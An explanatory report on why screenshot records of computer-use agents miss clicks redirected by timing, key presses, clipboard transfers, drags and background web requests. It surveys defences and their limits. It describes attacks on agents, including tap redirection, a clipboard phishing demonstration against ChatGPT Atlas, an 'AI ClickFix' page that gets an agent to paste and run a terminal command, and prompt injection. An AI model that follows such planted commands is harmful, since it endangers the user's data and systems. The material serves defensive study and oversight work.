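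On Android, Qian and colleagues redirected single taps in every trial with all six agents they tested. The redirected taps sent text messages, installed apps and granted permissions, none of which the attacking app had permission to do itself. One of the agents, AppAgent, chose its targets from the structured description of the interface, but the attack still worked because the agent then tapped the coordinates of the chosen element's centre.

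### Checking the screen just before the click

Xu's proposed defence takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and makes three comparisons:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point with the same square in the earlier screenshot.
- It compares the rest of the screen, and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows, and stops the click if a new window has a title that suggests an alert or warning.

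With Claude, this check caught all 180 window-level changes, including smaller banners and dialogs as well as the two kinds of window in the table. Different comparisons caught different changes. Comparing the area around the click point caught every window over the button, while comparing the list of open windows caught none of them. The whole check took less than a tenth of a second.

The image-comparison check stopped only 1 of 45 clicks made after an invisible page-level change, and Xu attributes that one to an unrelated animation. Adjusting the comparisons would not help when the two images are identical. Xu suggests also checking the DOM, but did not test this.

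There were no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but 30 trials can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%, and the rate could be much higher on a busy web page. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels. An animated advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels covers 75,000, so it could easily stop a click at the other end of the screen.

The check could also improve the record if the harness saved the new screenshot with the click. A reviewer would then see the screen as it was a fraction of a second before the click instead of several seconds before. Identifying the element that received the click would still require a separate log.

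### Agents that click elements instead of coordinates

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents in browsers on 14 cases, nine using pages they built and five using real websites, including the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon homepages. In five of the 14 cases, something moved, covered or replaced the target. In the others, the page updated a value such as a price, or a time limit expired.

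In the five cases where the target changed, seven agents failed every case and the other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, failed none. These three act on elements through the browser's structure, so a click on "Continue" still hits the button if it has moved. If the button has disappeared, the action usually fails with an error instead of clicking something else. Midscene read the page's structure but clicked by coordinates, and it failed all five.

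All ten agents failed the other nine cases. In one, the agent has to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price is $500 in the screenshot but rises to $700 while the agent is reasoning, so the ticket is over the limit by the time the agent clicks to buy it. The purchase page doesn't display the new price, so the screenshots would show a $500 ticket followed by a purchase page, and a reviewer would think the agent had followed its instructions.

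Warning the agent in its prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference. A monitor inside the browser did work. It records changes to the DOM and to the sizes of visible elements while the agent is reasoning. If it has recorded any change by the time the click is due, the software cancels the click and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added the monitor to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. None of these runs failed, and the monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

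A page can still change between the check and the click, but this gap was only about 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues tried to change the page during the gap by acting when the agent was likely to be finishing its reasoning. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one method and 3 of 1,000 with another.

The monitor also reacts to harmless changes, such as an advertisement refreshing, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary interruptions. Unlike Xu's check, it doesn't detect windows outside the browser. Using both seems sensible, but neither paper tested the combination. Jiang and colleagues would prefer browsers to accept a click with a condition attached, such as the identity of the target element, and carry it out only if the condition still holds.

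### What to do when the check fails

Cancelling a click leaves the agent with an unfinished step. The agent can take a new screenshot and run the model again, but that takes as long as the first attempt, and the screen may change again. Chen and Wang compared three ways to handle a cancelled click on tasks they built for this purpose. The table gives successes out of 100 for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change while the model reasons | Click anyway | Run the model again | Update the target |
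|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes a button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works well if the screen changes once and then stays still, as when a page finishes loading. With the slower drifting balloon, rerunning it reduced successes from 100 to zero, because the first click would still have hit the balloon and the later one missed.

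Updating the target means keeping the decision to click the balloon or enter the code, and taking only the new position or value from a fresh screenshot. The update took about a thousandth of a second. But Chen and Wang wrote these updates specially for each task, so it's unclear how well the method would work on an unfamiliar website. It also can't help if the right decision has changed, as in their task where a signal to buy turns into a signal to sell.

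A developer who uses such updates needs to log the final coordinates as well as the model's original answer. Otherwise the record will show a click at a position where none happened.

### How often it happens by accident

Attack studies say little about how often this fault occurs by accident. The chance that a click goes to the wrong element is roughly

$$P(\text{change during the gap}) \times P(\text{target moved or covered} \mid \text{change})$$

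An attacker tries to make both of these close to 1. A success rate of 100% therefore shows that nothing in the agent prevents the error once the conditions are right, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary programs create those conditions. Jiang and colleagues' tests on five websites don't measure this either, because the researchers chose sites that were known to change.

The gap measurements are more useful here, because they apply to accidents as well. Suppose something moves or covers the target at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance that this happens during a gap of $\Delta$ seconds is

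$$1 - e^{-\Delta/60}$$

The chance of a change is about 10% during Xu's mean gap of 6.51 seconds and about 0.2% during the 0.13 seconds that remain after Jiang and colleagues' check. The once-a-minute rate is invented, and real changes don't arrive evenly. Many come in the first seconds after a page opens, when the agent takes its first screenshot, so the first click on a new page is probably riskier than later ones.

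Data on ordinary websites is limited. Unlighthouse cites the 2025 Web Almanac, a survey of websites, as finding good layout shift scores on 81% of mobile pages and 72% of desktop pages. So more than a quarter of desktop pages moved more than Google recommends. Some of that movement will end before the agent takes its screenshot, and some will be far from the element it is trying to click. But pages with good scores can still have pop-ups, carousels and small shifts. The figures make accidental misclicks plausible, but they can't be converted into a misclick rate.

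Su and colleagues found that 9.6% of steps in the standard loop relied on a screenshot taken while the screen was moving. This is the closest figure from agents themselves, but most of those steps may have ended well.

Chen and Wang reviewed nine benchmarks in which the software keeps running while the agent reasons, including OSWorld and WebArena. Five record no timing, and none separates timing failures from other mistakes. Some failures that researchers have attributed to poor aim or poor reasoning may therefore be clicks on an outdated screenshot.

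Schmid and colleagues asked users how often they experience this problem, but surveys of people can't tell us how often agents do. People watch the screen as they move the mouse, so the gap between looking and clicking is much shorter for them. The usual design advice also assumes a human user. In the textbook *Human-Computer Interaction 3e*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues recommend locking a button for a few moments while its target is changing. A half-second lock would prevent many human errors but do almost nothing for an agent whose screenshot is six seconds old.

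Confirmation dialogs probably limit the damage from some accidents. In Qian and colleagues' tests, agents declined unexpected dialogs to confirm a deletion in 59 of 60 trials when nothing earlier had made the deletion seem part of the task. The dialog would also stay open while the agent reasoned, so it would normally appear in the screenshots. An accidental tap that answers a phone call or archives an email takes effect immediately, without any dialog.

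## Keyboard shortcuts and typed text that leave no trace

A reviewer can mark a click's coordinates on a screenshot, but a key press has no position. If it also leaves nothing visible, the screenshots contain no sign of it.

### What different keys leave on the screen

The easiest input to recover is text that stays where the agent typed it. A screenshot of an address form shows the street name in the field, although it doesn't show whether the agent typed it, pasted it or accepted a suggestion from the browser. Other keyboard input leaves less evidence:

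| Input | Example | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Masked text | A password | A row of dots |
| Text later cleared | A customer's name typed into a search box, then deleted | An empty search box |
| Save | Ctrl+S | At most a small change in the title bar or toolbar |
| Copy | Ctrl+C | Usually nothing new |
| Switch focus | Tab | Perhaps a thin outline around another field |
| Submit | Enter | Anything from a new page to no change |

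The dots in a password field may reveal the password's length, but not the password itself. An agent that enters the user's email password on an unfamiliar shopping site can produce the same screenshot as one that makes up a new password. Typing the email password could be consequential even if the agent never submits the form. An action log (the time-stamped list of inputs the agent sent) would distinguish the two cases, but it would also store the password in plain text. If the harness fills in passwords from a protected store, it can log the name of the entry it used instead of the password.

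Text that an agent types and then deletes matters if it has an effect while it is there. In a shared document, for example, other people may read a sentence before the agent deletes it.

A reviewer who sees "Enter" in an action log needs to know where the agent pressed it, because its effect varies. Enter starts a new line in a word processor, sends the message in many chat programs and activates the highlighted button in a dialog.

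### Different keys, same screenshots

Suppose a text editor shows a saved list of emergency contacts, with the cursor at the end. In the next screenshot, the list and the cursor are the same, but the title bar has a mark for unsaved changes. At least two sets of keys fit these screenshots:

| Keys | Effect | File on disk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x, Backspace | Adds a letter and removes it | Full list |
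| Ctrl+A, Delete, Ctrl+S, Ctrl+Z, right arrow | Deletes the list, saves the empty file, restores the text on screen and returns the cursor to the end | Empty |

The first set is harmless. After the second, the list exists only in the editor's memory and will be lost if the agent closes the window without saving. An agent might send these keys when replacing a document's contents and then reversing the change. If it sent them all in one batch, the harness would take no screenshot of the empty page.

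### How often models can recover the keys

Desktop-Delta Bench, a July 2026 test by Pillai and colleagues, measures how well models can work out an action from the screenshots before and after it. The team recorded people doing office tasks on Ubuntu Linux at ten frames a second, with synchronized input logs. For each action, the recording software set a window of about one second, then kept the last frame before the window and the first frame after it. It grouped keystrokes within a second of each other into one text entry and treated a shortcut such as Ctrl+S as a single action.

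Eight models each received 1,550 of these pairs, without the task instruction. They had to name the type of action and give its details, such as the exact text or keys. They couldn't answer that the frames were insufficient to identify the action.

The score for naming the type is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of a model's "key command" answers that were right, and recall $R$ is the share of actual key commands the model found. The table gives the best score by any model in each column.

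| Action | Pairs | Best F1 for the type | Best exact recovery of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1,098 | 0.96 | Scored by distance |
| Text entry | 135 | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Scroll | 33 | 0.72 | 90.9% (direction only) |
| Key command | 112 | 0.66 | 46.4% |

The other 172 pairs are drags, which the section *Copying, pasting and dragging* covers.

Noticing that someone typed is easier than reading what they typed. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest F1 for text entry but recovered the exact text only about two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result for exact text, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best for exact keys. Among the four open models, the best result for exact keys was 19.6%.

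The model identified 52 of the 112 key commands correctly (46.4%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 56%. The scoring was strict. If someone pressed the down arrow three times and the model answered with two presses, it got no credit, though a reviewer would rarely care about the difference. But Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three retries per pair and kept the best result, and someone reviewing a real session can't tell which of several guesses is best.

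### The pairs that reviewers removed

The recordings produced 2,732 pairs, and human reviewers removed 1,182 of them, or 43%. They removed a pair if the second frame didn't clearly reflect the action, or if more than one action could explain the change. Pillai and colleagues don't break down the removals by reason or by type of action.

Removing these pairs makes the scores too high as an estimate for ordinary sessions. Reviewers would have had to remove a Ctrl+C that changes nothing on the screen, for example, so the 46.4% applies only to key commands that a reviewer thought the frames could identify. The reviewers also saw the logged action next to the frames, which can make an action seem easier to identify than it is.

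Suppose a share $k$ of key commands would survive this review, and models recover $r_k$ of those and $r_d$ of the rest. Overall recovery is then

$$r = k \, r_k + (1 - k) \, r_d$$

If key commands were kept at the average rate, $k$ is 0.57. With $r_k$ at 46.4%, overall recovery would be about 26% if $r_d$ is zero, or about 31% if models correctly predicted one in ten of the removed commands. The true $k$ is unknown and may well be below 0.57, since clicks change something visible more often than key commands do.

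Key presses were also hard to detect in recordings without this kind of review. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) trained a model to find actions in screen recordings and tested it on 23 hours of video with logged input. The model found 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of the 842 key presses, and 60% of the key presses it reported were wrong. It was a small 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, so the gap between 8% and 46.4% can't be put down to the review alone. But it found most of the clicks and typing in the same videos, and Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result for key presses to their subtle visual evidence.

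On websites, typing is also harder to recognise than the Desktop-Delta Bench results suggest. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of screenshots from recorded web sessions and asked whether the user had clicked, typed or selected an option. The model with the best overall score recognised 69.6% of typing actions. It correctly identified both the action and any text typed or option selected in 65.4% of all pairs. Another model recognised 73.8% of typing actions, but only 55.3% of clicks.

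Part of the difficulty was legibility, because Yang and colleagues had shrunk the images to 512 pixels on the longer side. Doubling this limit raised the share of exact answers for all eight models they retested, in one case from 54.8% to 62.6%. They left submit and copy actions out of this test, so it doesn't measure the effect of resolution on the input that is hardest to see.

In the same study, one model still named the right action 43.1% of the time when its screenshots were replaced with black images, compared with 57.5% when it could see the screen, probably because some actions are more common than others. A judge working from screenshots could likewise give a plausible account of which keys were pressed with little evidence for it.

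### Using more frames and later evidence

Some developers infer keyboard input from longer stretches of video to produce training data. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* notes that typed letters are often easy to infer because they appear on the screen, but software can't label a copy command until the pasted text appears. The company claims that minutes of context solve this for almost any video, but it doesn't report how often its labels for copy commands are right. In its tests, an agent trained on the inferred labels learned typing more slowly than one trained on logged input, and the company attributes this to errors in the labels.

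A reviewer can use later screenshots in the same way, but not to find a copy that the agent never pasted.

The developer p(doom) warns in *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* that more frames can't reveal key presses that changed no pixels. The model it released infers input from ten frames spanning about two seconds. It scored an F1 of 0.86 on 44 checked clips, but it can miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence. An invented key press may be worse for a reviewer than a missing one, because it looks like a finding.

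*Watch and Learn* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving shortcuts such as Ctrl+C and Ctrl+Z out of its action-inference model. It argues that little is lost because most shortcuts have an equivalent menu item or toolbar button. That is reasonable for teaching an agent to do tasks, since the agent can use the menu, but it doesn't help someone find out whether an agent pressed a shortcut in a past session.

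It's unclear how far the Desktop-Delta Bench scores apply to agents' sessions. The recordings cover about 15 Linux applications, mostly for office work, and Windows and macOS have different shortcuts and visual cues. People performed the tasks, whereas an agent may enter a whole paragraph in a single action. The readers were all models, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a person would do. It also doesn't test passwords, because Pillai and colleagues excluded or redacted credentials.

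A real screenshot record also has longer gaps than the one-second windows in the test. But a reviewer often has the user's request and the agent's written reasoning, which the models didn't get. These can narrow the likely keys, although they describe what the agent meant to do, which may differ from what it pressed.

### Keyboard focus

An action log shows which keys the agent sent, but not where they went. The operating system delivers keystrokes to whichever window has keyboard focus, and that window's program passes them to the focused field or button. A logged click at least has coordinates, but an entry such as "type 4500" could be a price, a quantity or a message to a colleague.

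The visible signs of focus are small, such as a coloured outline or a blinking cursor. A screenshot taken while the cursor is blinked off won't show it.

Key logs can be hard to interpret because the same key press can do different things in different contexts. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people and agents use computers, gives the example of Shift+H, which types a capital H in a text field but jumps to a heading when a screen reader is running. To label a key press, the researchers' software uses a record of which element had focus and whether a screen reader was on, along with a dictionary of about 400 shortcuts.

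The Android benchmark *A3* (2025) reports many cases of agents typing before selecting the search bar or another field, but gives no rate. It suggests that training data may be the cause. Some people who recorded examples clicked a field before typing, while others skipped the click when the app had already selected the field. An agent could learn to skip the click without learning that this only works when the field is already selected.

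A program can also take focus while the agent is reasoning. Suppose an agent is writing interview notes for a hiring manager, and the candidate sends a chat message:

| Time | What happens | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The notes document is in front | Screenshot |
| 5.0 s | A small chat reply window opens and takes focus | Nothing |
| 6.0 s | The harness types "Do not hire, poor references" and presses Enter | The text and Enter, in the action log |
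| 6.3 s | The chat program sends the text to the candidate and closes the reply window | Nothing |
| 8.0 s | The notes document is in front, unchanged | Screenshot |

The agent sees that its sentence is missing and types it again, this time into the document. A reviewer would find the sentence twice in the action log but once in the document, and would naturally conclude that the first attempt failed, when in fact it revealed the decision to the candidate.

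If the harness had logged the focused window at 6.0 seconds, the log would show the chat program. Checking focus before typing, and stopping if the wrong window has it, would be better still. One check at the start may not be enough for a long text, because focus can change partway through. The first half of a sentence would then go to the document and the rest to the chat.

*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks that span several applications, describes an agent that was supposed to move data from Excel to Word but failed to switch windows and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. The action log would have shown the same paste shortcut if the agent had pasted into Word.

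### Keys sent and keys received

Even with the right window in focus, an application can receive different text from what the log shows. Many harnesses enter text by simulating key presses, which other software may process before the application does. In another *WindowsWorld* case, a Chinese input method intercepted the agent's simulated keystrokes and treated them as pinyin (Chinese spelled in Latin letters) to be converted into Chinese characters. This corrupted the text and triggered unintended shortcuts, which led to errors opening files.

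An action log that stores only the model's request would contain the intended text but none of these shortcuts. Logging the keystrokes as the harness sends them wouldn't help, because the conversion happens afterwards. The harness could instead read the field's contents after typing and store them with the request. That would expose corrupted text in an ordinary field, but not the unintended shortcuts. It may not work for passwords, since programs often hide the contents of password fields from the accessibility tree as well as the screen.

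## Copying, pasting and dragging

An action log can show that an agent pressed Ctrl+C in one window and Ctrl+V in another, but the entries look the same whether the agent copied a postcode or a list of customers. The data passes through the clipboard, which isn't normally visible on screen.

### How the clipboard works

The clipboard is a temporary store shared by the programs on a computer, and each new copy overwrites the last. A copied item often comes in several formats. When an agent copies part of a web page, the browser usually supplies a plain text version and an HTML version that includes links and formatting. A file manager supplies references to files. The program that receives the paste chooses a format, so one copy can produce different results in a text editor and a word processor.

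On some systems, copying doesn't transfer the data immediately. The source program only lists the formats it can supply, then provides the data when another program pastes. If the source program closes first, the paste may produce nothing.

On Windows, and on Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, almost any program the user is running can also read the clipboard. The newer Wayland system generally limits access to the window with keyboard focus. Recent versions of Android and iOS restrict apps further, and browsers usually require permission before a web page can read the clipboard. On a desktop, a program that reads a password from the clipboard usually leaves no sign on the screen.

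Three other features complicate this:

- Clipboard history keeps earlier items, so a password can remain available after the agent has copied something else.
- Synchronization sends copied items to the user's other devices. It can also work in reverse, so that something the user copies on a phone replaces what the agent copied on a laptop.
- Many Linux desktops have a separate selection buffer. Highlighting text stores it there, and a middle click pastes it, without any copy command.

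### What screenshots can't establish

A pasted sentence that is short and fully visible tells a reviewer most of what they need to know. But screenshots often can't establish:

- what the agent copied, since a copy command can fail and leave an older item on the clipboard
- where the data came from, since a phone number looks the same whichever customer's record it was in
- whether something replaced the item before the agent pasted it
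- what came with the visible content, such as link targets, comments, formatting or hidden spreadsheet columns

An agent may also copy something without pasting it. If it leaves an access code on the clipboard at the end of the session, the user might later paste the code into a chat by mistake.

### Three columns displayed, seven pasted

Suppose an agent has to send a colleague the names, departments and start dates of 40 employees. The spreadsheet has seven columns, but someone has hidden the four that contain salaries, bank details, home addresses and sick leave. The agent copies the visible table, pastes it into a document as an embedded spreadsheet, which is still a working spreadsheet, and sends the document.

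The screenshots show three columns in both the original and the document. If the embedded spreadsheet includes the hidden columns, the colleague can open it and see all seven. The document would then display 120 values but contain 280, so the agent would have disclosed 160 values that never appeared on the screen.

The format of the paste makes the difference:

| Pasted as | Columns displayed | Columns the colleague receives |
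|---|---|---|
| Picture | 3 | 3, as an image |
| Plain text without the hidden cells | 3 | 3 |
| Plain text with the hidden cells | 7 | 7 |
| Embedded spreadsheet | 3 | 7 |

Pasting the hidden cells as plain text also leaks them, but a reviewer could see that leak. The embedded spreadsheet can look almost the same as the harmless picture, so someone would need to open it and look for hidden columns. This example is hypothetical, and what a real program includes depends on its settings.

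### Web pages that change the clipboard

When an agent presses Ctrl+C on a web page, the browser notifies the page, and a script there can put different text on the clipboard. Some news sites use this to add a link to the source. A malicious page could replace an account number with another of the same length. The screenshot would show the original number highlighted, and a reviewer might not notice that the pasted one had different digits.

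A page can also write to the clipboard when the agent clicks an ordinary button. In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched its AI browser ChatGPT Atlas, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator demonstrated this on his website. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025), every button on the site placed a phishing link on the user's clipboard. He said the agent had "zero awareness" of the link because it was in the page's script rather than in the content the agent was reading.

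The harm would come later, when the user pasted the link into the address bar. Nolan (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that the link could lead to a site that steals passwords and login codes. By then, the agent's session might have ended. Its screenshots would show a normal click on a normal button, and an action log would show the same click with no copy command. This was a demonstration, and neither article reports that anyone lost data this way.

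An attacker could also put a misleading link behind a "copy link" button. SC Media describes a link with a small error that stops Atlas from recognizing it as a web address, so Atlas treats the pasted text as an instruction to its AI. The user might not notice the extra text until after submitting it.

In other attacks, the agent pastes the command itself. *User Execution*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attack methods, describes "ClickFix", in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste and run a malicious command. Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix* adapted this for computer-use agents, using a web page that put a command on the clipboard and then displayed instructions for the agent to paste it into a terminal. The site reports that the agent rarely refused. A screenshot taken after the paste could show the command, but if the agent pasted and ran it in one batch of actions,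 the next screenshot might show only the result.

These attacks are related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a page or document. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI expects some attacks of this kind on AI browsers to persist. But training an agent to recognize malicious instructions wouldn't prevent Pliny's attack, because the agent never received any. Reading the clipboard after each click would detect the change, although storing the contents would reduce the user's privacy.

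### Sharing a clipboard with the user

An agent that works on the user's own desktop, as Anthropic's Claude Code can on a Mac, may also share the user's clipboard. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that users approve each app the agent controls, along with any extra permissions such as clipboard access. The approval lasts for the session, so it doesn't show what the agent copied or when.

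If the user copies something between the agent's copy and its paste, the agent will paste the user's item. Suppose the user copies something every five minutes on average, at random moments, and the agent takes 6.51 seconds between copying and pasting, which is the average gap that Xu measured between a screenshot and the next action. The chance of a collision is

$$1 - e^{-6.51/300} \approx 2.1\%$$

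The chance of at least one collision over 20 such transfers is about 35%. The five-minute rate is made up, and users often stop working while an agent controls their screen, but the calculation shows how a small risk can add up in a long session.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch et al., 2026) avoids this by giving each agent a separate clipboard. It copies a running desktop into isolated branches, so an agent can try several approaches while the user keeps working. Each branch runs in a container, which separates its programs and files from those of other branches. If the containers used the host computer's display system, the clipboard would remain outside them. Restoring a container to an earlier version would then restore its programs but not its clipboard, and the two might no longer match.

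TClone runs a separate display system inside each container, so each container has its own clipboard, cursor, windows and input. Huang and colleagues say this stops users and agents from interfering with one another through shared interface state. It should also prevent two agents from pasting each other's data. A malicious page in one container could still change that container's clipboard.

TClone's experiments measured speed and memory use, so they don't show how often a shared clipboard causes errors. They suggest isolation can be practical. Creating 16 branches took TClone about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for CRIU, an existing tool for saving and restoring running programs.

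### Attacks on data transfers

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically generates attacks on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories between sessions. One of the paper's 12 attack strategies is "Clipboard and Dataflow Confusion", in which data reaches the wrong destination or hidden content travels with visible data. It covers copying and pasting, uploads, file selection and autofill. It also includes leftover data from an earlier transfer, such as when an agent pastes an old clipboard item into a new message.

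The category is useful because it covers the source, contents and destination of a transfer together. In the employee example, the agent used the right spreadsheet and wrote to the right colleague, but the contents were wrong, so checking only the source and destination would miss the error.

Li and colleagues compare the strategies in a chart but don't state a success rate for clipboard attacks. Across all strategies, attacks on OpenClaw succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while the rates for SeClaw, a system designed for security, were 10.5% and 13.0% in the two main groups of tests. These averages may not hold for clipboard attacks, because success varied greatly between strategies. The software also kept cases that had already worked in a trial run with OpenClaw, which probably raised the later success rates.

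None of these studies measures how often agents transfer the wrong data or include something hidden during ordinary copying and pasting. One of the 50 recorded tasks in Desktop-Delta Bench involves pasting a spreadsheet range that the person copied earlier, but Pillai and colleagues don't report results for that task separately.

### What a drag does

Dragging a file doesn't normally use the clipboard, so a clipboard log won't record it. The same movement of the mouse can also have different effects. On Windows, for example:

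| Where the agent drops the file | Usual effect | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| A folder on the same drive | Moves the file | It leaves its old folder |
| A folder on another drive | Copies the file | It stays where it was |
| A folder, with Alt held down | Creates a shortcut | It stays where it was |
| An upload area on a web page | Uploads the file | It stays where it was |

Holding Ctrl or Shift while dragging a file can change a move into a copy, or the reverse. The file manager usually shows which will happen in a label next to the cursor, but the label disappears when the agent releases the mouse button. A harness that treats the drag as one action won't take a screenshot during the drag. If the next screenshot shows only the destination folder, the reviewer can't tell whether the original file is still in its old folder.

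If the agent drops a contract on the folder below the intended one, other people may gain access to the contract. Both folders can look the same afterwards because neither displays its contents. Uploading a photo can also reveal where the user took it, if the file includes the location and the website doesn't remove it.

### How well models recover drags

Gemini 3.6 Flash was best at recognizing the 172 drags in Desktop-Delta Bench, with an F1 of 0.75 or 0.76 depending on its reasoning setting, compared with 0.96 for clicks. An earlier study, *Sharingan* (2024), also found that models reading actions directly from video frames did worse on dragging and selecting than on clicking, scrolling and typing.

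Most of the errors were missed drags. No model found more than 63.4% of the drags, so Gemini's higher F1 score required a precision of at least 94%, meaning that nearly every drag it reported was real.

The benchmark also measured how accurately models located the start and end of each drag. It took the larger of the two errors as a share of the screen's diagonal, then averaged the success rate over every error margin from 0 to 20%. The best score was 0.535 for drags and 0.857 for clicks. This makes the models look worse at locating drags than they are, because a missed drag counts as a failure at every margin. The score can be written as

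$$\text{score} = R\left(1 - \frac{\bar{e}}{0.20}\right)$$

where $R$ is the share of drags the model recognized and $\bar{e}$ is its average error on those drags, with any error above 20% counted as 20%. Since $R$ was at most 0.634, Gemini's average error was at most 3.1% of the diagonal. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 69 pixels. This is accurate enough to identify a window, but a row in a file list may be only 25 pixels high.

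Claude Opus 4.8 recognized drags almost as well, with an F1 of 0.725, but scored only 0.322 for location. The same calculation gives an average error of at least 8.7%, or about 190 pixels. So Pillai and colleagues are right that recognition was the main limit for the best model, but at least one other model also had trouble locating the endpoints.

As with key commands, real sessions are probably harder, because reviewers removed the unclear pairs. The benchmark also required only the drag's start and end points, so a model could get full marks without determining whether the person held down Ctrl or whether the drag moved or copied a file.

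## Network requests, autosave and prefetching

A browser can send data while the agent is reading, typing or waiting, often without any change on the screen.

Each request from a browser to a server contains a method such as GET or POST, an address, headers with details such as login cookies, and sometimes a body with further data. The server's response includes a status code, such as 200 for success. A network log records these requests and responses, while a screenshot shows only what the page displays as a result.

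### Requests that leave the picture unchanged

Opening a page sets off a burst of requests for its text, images and scripts. More follow for as long as the page stays open:

| Cause | Example | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Page script | A delivery form looks up addresses as the agent types | Perhaps a list of suggestions |
| Autosave | An email program stores a draft on its server when typing stops | Perhaps a small "Draft saved" |
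| Analytics | A script reports clicks and scrolling | Nothing |
| Prefetching | The browser loads a search result before anyone clicks it | Nothing |
| Closing the page | A script sends a last report as the tab closes | A different page |

On a page that autosaves, a visit that looks harmless can have lasting effects. Suppose a user asks an agent which privacy settings a website offers. The agent switches on "Public profile" to read the explanation that appears, then presses the browser's back button, expecting to discard the change. But the page has no "Save" button because it saves each setting immediately. The screenshots show a switch in the "on" position and then the previous page, so a reviewer could easily assume the agent never saved anything.

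Requests sent as a page closes are even harder to see. A script can give the browser a short message to send after the page has closed, when a screenshot can no longer show the page.

### Reading, changing and prefetching

In HTTP, the web's basic protocol, GET requests are meant only to read data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests can create, alter or remove it. Browsers rely on this rule when they reload or prefetch a GET link without asking the user. But nothing enforces it, so a site's developers can make a GET request change data too.

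Suppose a hotel's booking page has a "Cancel booking" link, and the server cancels the booking when it receives a GET request for the link. To make the site feel faster, a script prefetches every link that comes into view. An agent opens the page to look up the check-in time, and the script cancels the booking. The screenshot still shows the booking as confirmed, because the server produced the page before the cancellation. An action log wouldn't record the cancellation either, since the agent never clicked the link. A network log would contain the request, often with a header that marks it as a prefetch.

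A well-built site would use POST for the cancellation, or open a page with a button that the user has to press.

Links in emails carry a similar risk. Some security software opens the links in incoming messages to check them for malicious content. If opening a link is enough to confirm a subscription, the software can subscribe the user before the agent reads the email. The request may come from the security company's server, in which case neither the screenshots nor a network log on the agent's machine will show it.

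Sites also break the rule the other way, by using POST for complicated searches. The HTTP method is therefore a useful first filter for a reviewer, but it can't show for certain whether a request changed anything.

### A form that the agent fills in and abandons

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out what private health insurance would cost. The agent starts filling in an insurer's quote form but gives up at the phone number field because the user hasn't provided a number.

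| Time | What happens on the screen | What the browser sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The form opens, and the harness takes a screenshot | The usual requests for the page |
| 8 s | The agent types the user's email address and moves to the next field | The email address, to a marketing company |
| 16 s | The agent selects "Type 1 diabetes", and the harness takes a screenshot | A draft with both answers, to the insurer |
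| 25 s | The agent closes the tab | A report that the visitor left at the phone number, to an analytics company |
| 27 s | The harness takes a screenshot of another page | Nothing related to the form |

The insurer has the user's email address and diagnosis, and the marketing company has the email address. The screenshots show a partly completed form and no submission, so a reviewer would reasonably conclude that the information never left the machine. The user might find out that it did only when the insurer emails them an invitation to finish the application.

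This example is invented, but it needs no unusual technology. A script can read a field as soon as the agent types in it and send the contents at any time. An agent can't tell from a screenshot what the page's scripts are doing, so it makes sense that OpenAI's rule counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it.

*Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this practice. The study sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites to fill in email and password fields without submitting them. When the browser visited from the EU, 1,844 sites sent email addresses to tracking, marketing or analytics companies without consent. When it visited from the US, 2,950 did. On 52 sites, scripts that record visits for the site's owner also collected passwords.

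The US figure is about 3% of the sites. At that rate, an agent that abandoned forms on 20 unrelated sites would have a 45% chance of leaking an email address at least once. The rate among sites with an email field must be higher, since many sites in the crawl had no such field. However, practices may have changed since 2022.

A more recent recording shows a checkout page sending a request before the agent submitted anything. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks on live websites. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. It had entered an email address, a name and part of the street address when the run ended. It never clicked the button to continue, but the browser had already sent a checkout "proposal" to Shopify, the shop's e-commerce platform, with the street, city and phone fields empty.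 Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the request included the name and email address, so the case doesn't establish that the form leaked what the agent typed.

### Blocking the one request that commits a task

ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. Zhang and colleagues had to stop each task just before its final step to avoid placing hundreds of unwanted orders. A person first completed each task and identified the request that would commit it, such as the one that places the order. The team recorded that request's address pattern, method and required fields.

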